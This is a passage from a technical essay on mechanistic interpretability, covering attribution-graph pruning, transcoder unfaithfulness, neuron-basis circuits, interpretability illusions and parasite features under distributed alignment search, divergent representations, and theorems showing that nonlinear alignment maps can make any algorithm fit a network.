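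Mazur and colleagues also tested whether graphs help to choose interventions. The generator tends to draw a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for a white one. They suppressed a feature for red together with three others. This gave the requested color in 82.1 percent of images when the three came from the graph and in 76.7 percent when they were the features most often active alongside the red one, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the features from the graph destroyed the object in only 13.8 percent of images, compared with 21.7 percent for the others. In this comparison, knowing the graph's arrows gave only a modest advantage over knowing which features occur together.

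### What the graph leaves out

To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues first make every arrow's strength positive and rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table of strengths, the total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the arrows responsible for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and all but one in 500 arrows.

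The cost appears in the completeness score, which is unrelated to the circuit measures of the same name. It is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from identified sources and not from error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. Anything pruned counts as error. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt, which asks for the acronym of another invented organization:

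| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90 percent | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80 percent (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70 percent | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to read but raises the unexplained part from 13 to 30 percent. The diagrams in the paper are even smaller. They show the parts that the researchers found most interesting and sometimes omit necessary but "boring" features, such as one that recognizes that the prompt is a math problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much of the behavior these diagrams account for, so a pruned graph's score doesn't apply to the diagrams that most readers see.

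Because attention is frozen, even an unpruned graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The model presumably attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph leaves this out. Likewise, when the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but left out how the model recognized 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this problem made the graph "essentially useless".

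Error nodes hide a different part of the computation. They have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so tracing back from the output stops when it reaches them. In one example, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. Such prompts differ from the transcoder's training data, so its errors on them are likely to be large. People investigating a model's safety often care about these unusual prompts.

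By default, the graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity is the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that a familiar name switches off. Explaining why the model answers a question about a stranger instead of admitting ignorance requires knowing why those features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works only if the researcher already has some idea of what to compare.

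### The right output by the wrong steps

Everything so far concerns missing information. A transcoder can also supply false information, as Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed with a network that computes absolute values. The network handles each number in its input separately, using two neurons:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns this solution almost exactly. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. The original network treats $p$ like any other input and needs three active neurons for it. But the training penalty rewards the transcoder for using fewer active features, so it learned a special feature for $p$:

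$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

This feature detects $p$ and produces the whole answer at once. The transcoder had memorized an input that the original network had not. This happened even when $p$ made up only about 5 percent of the data. More repetition and a stronger penalty each made memorization more likely.

Suppose, for example, that $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On $p$, the special feature's activation is $3 - 2 = 1$, so it outputs the correct values 1, 1, 1 for the first three numbers. Now reduce the first number to 0.5. The original network outputs 0.5, 1, 1, but the special feature's activation falls to 0.5, so by itself it outputs 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. Changing one number changes all three of the feature's outputs, so an attribution graph for $p$ would include arrows that correspond to nothing in the original network.

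As a possible remedy, Olah suggests also training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, which measures how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy model, this removed the memorized feature, although some of the ordinary features were still slightly wrong. Olah calls these results very preliminary and doesn't recommend an exact match in real networks, where a neuron that helps to represent several concepts would add irrelevant terms to the Jacobian. Even an ordinary transcoder's errors are limited, because it has to produce the right result after every layer. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after each step, which would probably force them to use the same algorithm.

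Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because a feature can write directly to layers far ahead of it. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model continues with "Denmark". Ameisen and colleagues traced this completion with both kinds of transcoder. The graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaced them all with features in layer 1. This shortcut is useful if the seven features only pass the same information forward. But in the layer-by-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. None of this appeared in the cross-layer graph. If the original model works this way too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

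The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. For each active feature, it depends on the combined size of the feature's writes across all layers. If a feature writes equally strongly to each layer, that size grows with the square root of the number of layers, so writing to four layers instead of one only doubles it. Four separate features would each incur their own penalty. The penalty also levels off for strongly active features, so writing to additional layers can add almost nothing to their penalty.

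Suppose a network first computes whether $a$ and $b$ differ and whether $c$ and $d$ differ, and then whether both pairs differ. Four of the 16 possible inputs give a final "yes". A cross-layer transcoder could have one early feature for each of these four inputs, with each feature writing the final answer directly into the later layer. All the activations would be correct, but the graph would have no arrows from the two comparisons to the answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with known steps and finds that widely used penalties can encourage it. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but the two kinds of transcoder sometimes suggest very different mechanisms for the same behavior.

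If cross-layer transcoders tend to remove intermediate steps, then a step that survives, like "Texas" in the Dallas question, is less likely to be an artifact of the method. A direct arrow from input to output is weaker evidence that the model skipped intermediate steps, because the transcoder may have removed them. Cross-layer transcoders do have advantages that explain their popularity. On one example prompt, they allowed 61 percent of the influence on the output to be traced back to the words of the prompt, compared with 37 percent for layer-by-layer transcoders. Average path lengths were also shorter, at 2.3 steps rather than 3.7, although some of that difference may come from removing steps the model actually takes.

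### Neurons or features?

One way to avoid errors of imitation is to use the network's own neurons as the nodes. The usual argument against this is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues compared the features of two kinds of transcoder with neurons, after setting all neuron activations below a threshold to zero. They found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on the measures they used for reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, but they still expected graphs of raw neurons to yield "plenty of interesting insights".

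*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by researchers at Transluce and Stanford University, objects that Ameisen and colleagues did not report the simplest comparison, which would have replaced transcoder features with unthresholded neurons and kept the rest of their method the same. The paper also argues that earlier studies should have used the neurons' own activations instead of the MLP block's outputs, in which the final weights have already mixed the neurons together. Using the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

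About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect circuit faithfulness scores on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B when the experiment also used a better method for estimating each neuron's importance. These circuits were as good as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The experiment didn't include cross-layer transcoder features, so it doesn't show that neurons are as good as those.

The Transluce team also repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Automatic tracing found 257 important neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. Changing a group's activations altered the model's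 top answer for every group except "state". In a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Finding the Texas step in a different model, without using a transcoder, is good evidence that the step wasn't an artifact of the transcoder, although the researchers knew which groups they were looking for.

Neurons need no training and leave no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. But using neurons doesn't solve the other problems. The Transluce method still freezes attention to calculate its arrows, and it needed about 100,000 arrows to exceed 80 percent faithfulness on subject-verb agreement. The paper acknowledges that a reasonably comprehensive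 circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Two publications from Goodfire, an interpretability company, have made a much broader case for neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Jobs that seem unrelated often share a history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

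The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measures another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more systematically. This model sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in these experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents also described each neuron they studied, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were right 95 percent of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which is much easier to rule out than text on a closely related subject.

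In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how far these results generalize, pointing out that the figure of 92.2 percent came from one model and left out an expert that is always active. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9 percent increase in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A graph that included all of them would therefore be much bigger for the largest model.

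In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong author, testingthewaters (2026), argued that how readable neurons seem depends on the prompts used to test them. Researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate unexpected and harmful behavior, but a neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary text may behave differently in unusual situations. The scrambled malware request showed that the same objection applies to transcoders, which also learn from ordinary text.

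Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that a neuron with several meanings may not be a serious problem for a graph of a single prompt. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but a prompt will normally involve only one of these uses. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1 percent of the time or less. But an existing automatic description of the "John" neuron, based on the texts that activate it, didn't mention John. A graph could therefore place the correct neuron correctly but give it a misleading label.

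## Can a wrong graph pass the intervention tests?

Interchange interventions showed that the rival graph for the same-different task was wrong, even though its outputs were always correct. They are less reliable when researchers first search the network for a direction that makes the graph pass, as they do with distributed alignment search (DAS). A swap along a learned direction can connect two quantities that the network does not connect, and the output may then change as the graph predicts.

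### A patch that joins two idle directions

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 if a certain name comes first in the sentence and −1 if it comes second, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on every input, though changing it would affect later layers. The layer therefore plays no part in how the network uses name order. If the activations are (1, 0) on the base input and (−1, 0) on the source input, replacing either neuron's base value alone with its source value leaves the output unchanged.

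We can also swap along the diagonal, using the sum and difference of the two neurons as coordinates. We replace the base input's sum of 1 with the source input's sum of −1 and keep the base input's difference of 1. Only (0, −1) has this new sum and difference. The swap therefore moves the second neuron from 0 to −1, so later layers respond, and their response depends on the name order in the source input.

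Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this effect an interpretability illusion. They called the first neuron "causally disconnected" and the second "dormant". In their toy network, such a swap can produce exactly the right answer. The network takes a number $x$, stores $(x, 0, x)$ in three neurons, and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals $x$. The third neuron carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping the sum of the first two neurons gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5.

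To look for the illusion in a real model, Makelov and colleagues returned to the task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used DAS to search for a single direction for whether that name comes first or second, both in the residual stream after layer 8 and in the hidden neurons of layer 8's MLP block. Earlier work had found that this MLP block contributes little to the task. They then measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100 percent reduction means that, on average, the model no longer prefers either name.

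| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

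The direction in the MLP block had a substantial effect, yet swapping all the block's neurons slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect also disappeared without the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore. There is plenty of room for such a part, because those weights turn 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the block's activations have no influence on what it writes. In the residual stream, the three swaps had broadly similar effects. (There the "disconnected part" is only an approximation, namely whatever the three name mover heads don't read.)

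Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in any MLP block that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The block's input then contains the property they communicate, so some combination of its neurons will track it, and its output weights can write in practically any direction. The block needn't have learned anything about the task, since they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

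### Can a genuine feature rely on activity that later layers ignore?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the team behind DAS, object to the word "illusion". A layer's activations vary across inputs in some directions, and later weights ignore some directions, but the two sets need not be perpendicular. The team concludes that a good feature will usually have a part that later layers ignore, and that finding such a part is no reason to call the feature false.

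Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the toy network's third neuron, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the faithful one. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so only movement along (0, 2, 1) affects it. The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an effective part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When Wu and colleagues patch with the effective part alone, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The faithful neuron loses 80 percent of its effect and fails the test meant to expose illusions.

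That figure depends on using the effective part at its reduced length. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length one, and if we rescale the effective part to that length, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the result worse, but this seems to be a mistake. The illusory direction also passes after rescaling, because its effective part points along (0, 2, 1) too. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as the faithful neuron. Either way, the test doesn't single out the illusory direction in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that it isn't a general criterion.

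Makelov and colleagues had conceded something similar. In rotated coordinates, the illusory direction in the toy network's hidden layer carries the signal, and other directions are disconnected and dormant. One could likewise say that the MLP block in GPT-2 contains two real signals about name order that normally cancel. They consider this unlikely, partly because near-perfect cancellation would have to be common and partly because the random block had such a direction too. The random block seems to me the strongest evidence in the dispute, because if a search succeeds whatever the weights are, its success can't be evidence about what training put there.

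Wu and colleagues also argue that a careful user of DAS would not have believed anything the experiments found. The direction in the MLP block flipped only 4.2 percent of answers, which they count as finding no structure. The other measure, how much the model's preference for the right name falls, can look impressive even when no answer changes. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about half. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so a component matters if intervening on it halves the preference, even if that alone doesn't flip the answer.

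In a second experiment, they had found directions in GPT-2 XL that made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, again through a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on that same pair. Such a test could only support a graph that returns the source input's answer, and that graph is true of almost any model. These criticisms are fair, but they left open whether a wrong graph can also reach a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new inputs.

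### Parasite features

A wrong graph can pass the intervention tests, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper begins with a thought experiment about a language model that handles English grammar correctly. One layer is given an extra neuron that is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. The same layer also contains a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

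Swapping activations along the diagonal between the new neuron and this direction makes the direction change with the neuron's value. With "The man next to the counter" as the base input and "The woman next to the counter" as the source, the swap can change the next word from "is" to "are". A graph with an arrow from the subject's gender to the verb's number then appears to describe the model, even though the neuron that supplies the gender has no effect on the rest of the model.

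Real models already have directions that distinguish masculine from feminine subjects, so nobody has to add a neuron. Sutter and colleagues call these discriminative directions, and they call a direction that controls an output a steering direction. When an alignment map joins a discriminative direction to a causally unrelated steering direction, the combination is a parasite feature. Unlike the dormant direction in the earlier illusion, the steering direction can be one the model uses all the time. The model may also use the discriminative direction for something else, such as choosing between "he" and "she".

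Their main theorem states when a linear alignment map can make this connection. Swapping one coordinate under such a map changes the base input's activations $h_b$ to

$$h = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w$$

where $h_s$ are the source input's activations, $r$ is the direction in which the map reads the difference between the two inputs, and $w$ is the direction in which it writes the result. With a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same. With a general linear map they can differ, and $w$ can have any length. The theorem has three assumptions:

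- **Discrimination:** along some direction, every input with the property lies above a threshold $\delta_d$, and every input without it lies below $-\delta_d$.
- **Steering:** along another direction, states above a threshold $\delta_s$ produce one kind of output, and states below $-\delta_s$ produce the opposite kind.
- **Separation:** the network's ordinary states satisfy

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}} > \frac{\text{max}+\delta_s}{2\,\delta_d}$$

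Here "gap" is the smallest distance between an ordinary state and a steering threshold, and "max" is the largest distance of any ordinary state from zero along the steering direction. "Spread" is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs with the same value of the property. Under these assumptions, some invertible linear map makes the graph pass every swap.

For example, suppose a model adds two-digit numbers, and one direction records whether the last digits produce a carry. The value along this direction is between 1.1 and 1.3 if they do and between −1.3 and −1.1 if they don't, so $\delta_d$ can be 1 and the spread is 0.2. The value along a perpendicular direction stays between −0.2 and 0.2 on ordinary inputs. Pushing that value above 1 raises the answer by ten, and pushing it below −1 lowers the answer by ten. The gap is 0.8, and the condition holds easily,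 since $0.8/0.2 = 4$ and $(0.2+1)/2 = 0.6$.

Suppose the map moves the steering coordinate by one unit for each unit of difference it reads. If both inputs have a carry, the steering coordinate moves by at most 0.2 and stays well inside the thresholds, so the answer doesn't change. If the base input has a carry and the source input has none, the coordinate moves down by at least 2.2, and the answer falls by ten. Both results match the predictions of a graph with a carry node, but the model in this example doesn't have to use its record of the carry.

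Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, which DAS normally uses. This theorem needs stricter assumptions because a rotation can't amplify the difference it reads. In particular, $\delta_d$ must exceed $\text{max}+\delta_s$, which it doesn't in this example. The two theorems are troubling partly because they concern such simple maps, whereas critics of causal abstraction usually worry about unrestricted nonlinear ones.

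The proofs tacitly require that the network already gives the graph's answers when nobody intervenes. They show that swaps between inputs with the same property don't change the output, which supports the graph only if that output already matched the graph's answer. The gender graph doesn't meet this requirement. An ordinary model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", so comparing outputs would be enough to reject the graph.

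### From a subject's gender to a carried digit

Sutter and colleagues nevertheless tested the gender graph on the language model Pythia-1B, as a case where they could be confident the feature was spurious. They trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates, one of which they swapped. These swaps gave the subject's gender strong control over the verb's number, most of all in layer 4. Plain rotations had a weaker but noticeable effect in Pythia. In GPT-2 Medium, they did as well as the more flexible maps, and the best one made the intended verb forms about 13 times more likely relative to the alternatives.

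The carry digit is a more realistic case because researchers have seriously proposed it. In the graph, the model adds the last digits, adds the first digits, and adds one to the first-digit sum if there is a carry. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99 percent of two-digit sums right, so comparing outputs can't rule out this graph. If the base input is 27 + 64 and the source input is 18 + 11, swapping the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had found no suitable coordinate. With the more flexible maps, a coordinate in layer 20 gave the predicted answer in at least 96.6 percent of swaps on new sums.

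The same method could also make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, again with at least 96.6 percent success. A graph in which Llama adds seven when it carries a one is certainly wrong, yet it scores as high as the version with ten. The high score is therefore almost no evidence for the version with ten, although that version could still be true, since a genuine feature would also pass.

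To interpret the map, Sutter and colleagues plotted how the answer changed across its two coordinates. They moved a randomly chosen prompt's activations to each point on a grid and recorded the change. Prompts with and without a carry formed two separate clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The regions where the answer rose or fell by ten lay at opposite ends of the other diagonal.

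So moving a prompt with a carry to where the prompts without a carry lie has no effect, provided both coordinates move. Swapping only one coordinate pushes the state off to the side, where the answer changes. Likewise, swapping both neurons in the two-neuron example would have done nothing.

For comparison, they trained a map on a feature that the model should use, the influence of a subject's number on the verb's number. In this landscape, prompts with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region for plural verbs. Moving a prompt from one cluster to the other therefore changes the verb's number, so the same direction can both distinguish the inputs and steer the output.

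They also removed the two carry coordinates from Llama. Its accuracy was then 98.8 percent, compared with 99.1 percent normally and an average of 99.12 percent after removing random pairs of coordinates. Close to half of random two-digit sums involve a carry, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should have made many more mistakes.

Still, a small drop doesn't show that the model wasn't using the coordinates. Like GPT-2 small with its backup heads, Llama might have a second record of the carry, or it might compute the carry again after layer 20. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that a genuine carry feature might exist in a nonlinear form that their maps can't find.

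They also have no precise definition of "causally unrelated", though they offer two sufficient signs: that the two quantities are unrelated in the training data, and that moving along one direction doesn't affect how the other controls the output. The first clearly applies to gender and verb number. It doesn't apply to addition, where the carry determines the tens digit, so the diagnosis there rests on the landscape, the ablation and the false graphs that passed. Together, these results are good evidence that this particular map is parasitic, but not that Llama lacks a carry variable.

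### States the network never reaches by itself

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that a swap can create a state unlike anything the network produces on its own, even when both of its ingredients come from real inputs. Researchers often assume that such ingredients make the result realistic. Suppose that the natural states of some class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the center. They prove that every shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes contains some pair of states with this problem.

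Such divergent representations are common in practice. Grant and colleagues examined three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a variant of DAS. All three shifted the distribution of states by more than natural samples differ from one another.

Some of these shifts are harmless. If no later layer uses the unnatural part of a state, it doesn't affect the output. A new combination of values can also be harmless. Suppose two quantities usually rise and fall together, but the network uses only the sign of the second. Replacing a positive value of the second with a smaller positive one creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but it doesn't change the output. Whether such a shift is harmless still depends on the researcher's claim, because it may change the layers in between and mislead someone studying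 them.

The harmful cases occur when an unnatural state activates a normally silent pathway. Grant and colleagues construct a network that answers A if at least one of three ReLU neurons is active and B otherwise. On natural inputs of class A, either the first or the second neuron is active. The third computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)$ and is never active on natural inputs. To turn a B into an A, they add the average difference between the classes, which changes the input (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two neurons stay silent, but the third now outputs 0.5, so the network answers A. The researcher hoped for this answer, but the network never reaches it through the third neuron on natural inputs.

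An intervention can also cause a change that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of this network, a separate context signal can produce a third answer, C. Without the intervention, the signal must be at least 1 to do this, but after the intervention, any signal above 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only signals of 0.75 or below would always see the expected answer, A, and have no reason to suspect a problem.

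The dormant direction in the original illusion is an extreme case of divergence, because natural inputs never activate it. Parasite features are harder to detect by looking for divergence, because their steering direction may be active on many ordinary inputs. The altered state can then be one that often occurs in the network, just not on the inputs in question.

### Checks for a false match

Makelov and colleagues recommended searching the residual stream, because an earlier component can't send information past it at the same token position. That advice helps against the illusion they described, but both of Sutter and colleagues' main examples came from the residual stream. Comparing the effect of swapping a direction with that of swapping the whole state also helps, but it can mislead. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the two effects are identical for the illusory direction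 in the toy network. In GPT-2, swapping the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful had a larger effect than swapping the whole state.

A better control is to fit the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, to graphs known to be false. If a map can be fitted that makes a carry add seven, a good score for a carry that adds ten is not enough evidence on its own. Repeating the search in a network with random weights serves the same purpose. For maps with two coordinates, it also helps to plot the model's output across them, which shows whether ordinary inputs already lie where the model gives the corresponding outputs.

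Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far interventions push a network from its natural states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for Google's Gemma 3. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, and their lengths changed by no more than 10 percent. The high similarity offers limited reassurance, because 95 percent of pairs of natural activations were at least 0.997 similar. A comparison between two neighboring token positions is more convincing. The patched activations were equally similar to the originals at both positions, but patching recovered 24.3 percent of the model's confidence at one position and none at the other, so the effect is unlikely to come from a general disturbance.

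*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automates part of this check. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average natural one, allowing for how much activations normally vary in each direction, and flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score, and "harmless" otherwise. These labels are crude, since a patch that works as intended should also have a large effect. The threshold also looks too low for large components, because if activations follow a bell curve in 768 dimensions, a typical natural one is at a distance of about 28 by this measure.

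Training the map can also discourage unnatural states. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the same values in the graph. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On artificial data, maps trained with the penalty also did better on a group of classes they hadn't seen, and maps that had produced more divergence tended to do worse on those classes. The penalty makes activating a hidden pathway less likely but can't rule this out, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless.

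They also advise testing interventions in varied contexts, though no one can test every context. The most informative contexts are those where a genuine feature and a parasite should behave differently. The swaps between month questions and plain sums in Llama-3.1-8B were such a test, because a direction that only steered the model towards the right month would have no obvious way to produce the predicted sums.

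## Can many different graphs fit the same network?

On Llama-3.1-8B, a false graph in which a carry adds seven scored as high as the graph in which it adds ten, and each needed only a linear map. With more complicated maps, many more graphs can pass. Philosophers of mind encountered an extreme form of this problem long before large language models existed.

### Rocks and automata

Shagrir (2012) recounts in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that almost every physical system implements every finite computation. They were attacking the idea that a brain has a mind because it runs the right program. If a rock runs that program too, the program can't explain why the brain has a mind and the rock doesn't.

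The argument needs only a finite automaton, a device with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Suppose the automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun goes through four physical states in four minutes. If we label the first and third "A" and the second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order. Nothing restricts the labels, so the same method works for any sequence. Searle's example was the wall behind him, which he said was running the word processor WordStar under some description of its molecules.

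Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails because the labels match only one sequence of states that actually occurred, while an automaton's rule also covers what would have happened from other states. Chalmers therefore required the physical system's causal structure to match the automaton's. In his account, an automaton's states have several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the rule requires. Few systems will meet that requirement for a given automaton.

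Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the weaker claim that, over a finite time, every open physical system implements an automaton's trace, the sequence of states it goes through on one run. This does little to undermine experiments on neural networks, because researchers want to know what happens when they change something, and a trace doesn't show that. Shagrir argued for a conclusion more relevant here, that even theories like Chalmers's allow a single system to implement several different complex automata at once.

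Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise. Each node needs its own group of variables, and the graph and the network must respond the same way to every permitted intervention. These conditions rule out the rock, but how much else they rule out depends on the alignment map.

### From any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that triviality returns if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. The theorem concerns a network and an algorithm for the same task, and it makes five assumptions:

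1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of sentences and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to give each node of the algorithm a neuron of its own and leave at least one spare neuron in each layer.
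5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has a reversible map that makes all interchange interventions on the network match the algorithm, including interventions on several nodes at once. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then 100 percent for each of these algorithms.

The assumptions are fairly mild. The paper proves that the second holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding, even though a network could easily discard information. Among 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network, the researchers also found no two with the same activations.

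The same-different task with objects of 0 and 1 shows how the proof works. There are 16 possible inputs, so let $h_n$ be a layer's activations on input number $n$. Suppose we want to find a node $X$ in this layer. We define a map $\phi$ to two new coordinates, the first for $X$ and the second for everything else:

$$\phi(h_n) = (n,\,n)$$

Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can certainly read the value of $X$ from the first. Swapping that coordinate from source input $s$ into base input $b$ gives the pair $(s, b)$. If the two inputs differ, no input produces this pair by itself, so we are free to choose which activations it stands for. The pair tells us which inputs were involved, and we can work out what the graph would answer after this swap. We then choose activations from which the network gives that answer:

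$$\phi^{-1}(s,\,b) = \text{activations from which the network outputs } \mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow s}(b)$$

The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. A small enough change in the activations leaves the answer the same, so there are infinitely many of them, and each of the $16 \times 15 = 240$ mismatched pairs can have its own. The network then gives the graph's answer after every swap, whatever the graph is. The full proof builds such a map layer by layer, for any number of nodes and an unlimited list of inputs.

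The map in this construction is a lookup table that contains the graph's output for every swap. The network only has to turn the chosen activations into an output.

When a network discards information, some false graphs no longer fit it. In the hand-built network for the same-different task, all four neurons of the first hidden layer are zero whenever both pairs match, so the theorem's second assumption fails. For example, the inputs 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 produce identical activations there. The rival graph that stores the first object requires different values for these two inputs, and no map can produce different values from identical activations. A trained network may shrink the difference between such activations without removing it, and the theorem then still applies.

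### Perfect scores in untrained networks

Proving that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so the researchers trained maps by gradient descent and tested them on new swaps. They also tried networks with random weights, which don't solve the task and so fall outside the theorem. They compared maps that assign individual neurons to nodes, maps that rotate the activations as DAS does, and maps that pass the activations through a reversible neural network, which can compute complicated nonlinear functions.

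The network for the same-different task had three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. With rotations, the verdicts on the two pairs were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. But with nonlinear maps the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so the rotation result doesn't by itself show where the network stores the verdicts. When the network had random weights, the most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80 percent in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50 percent.

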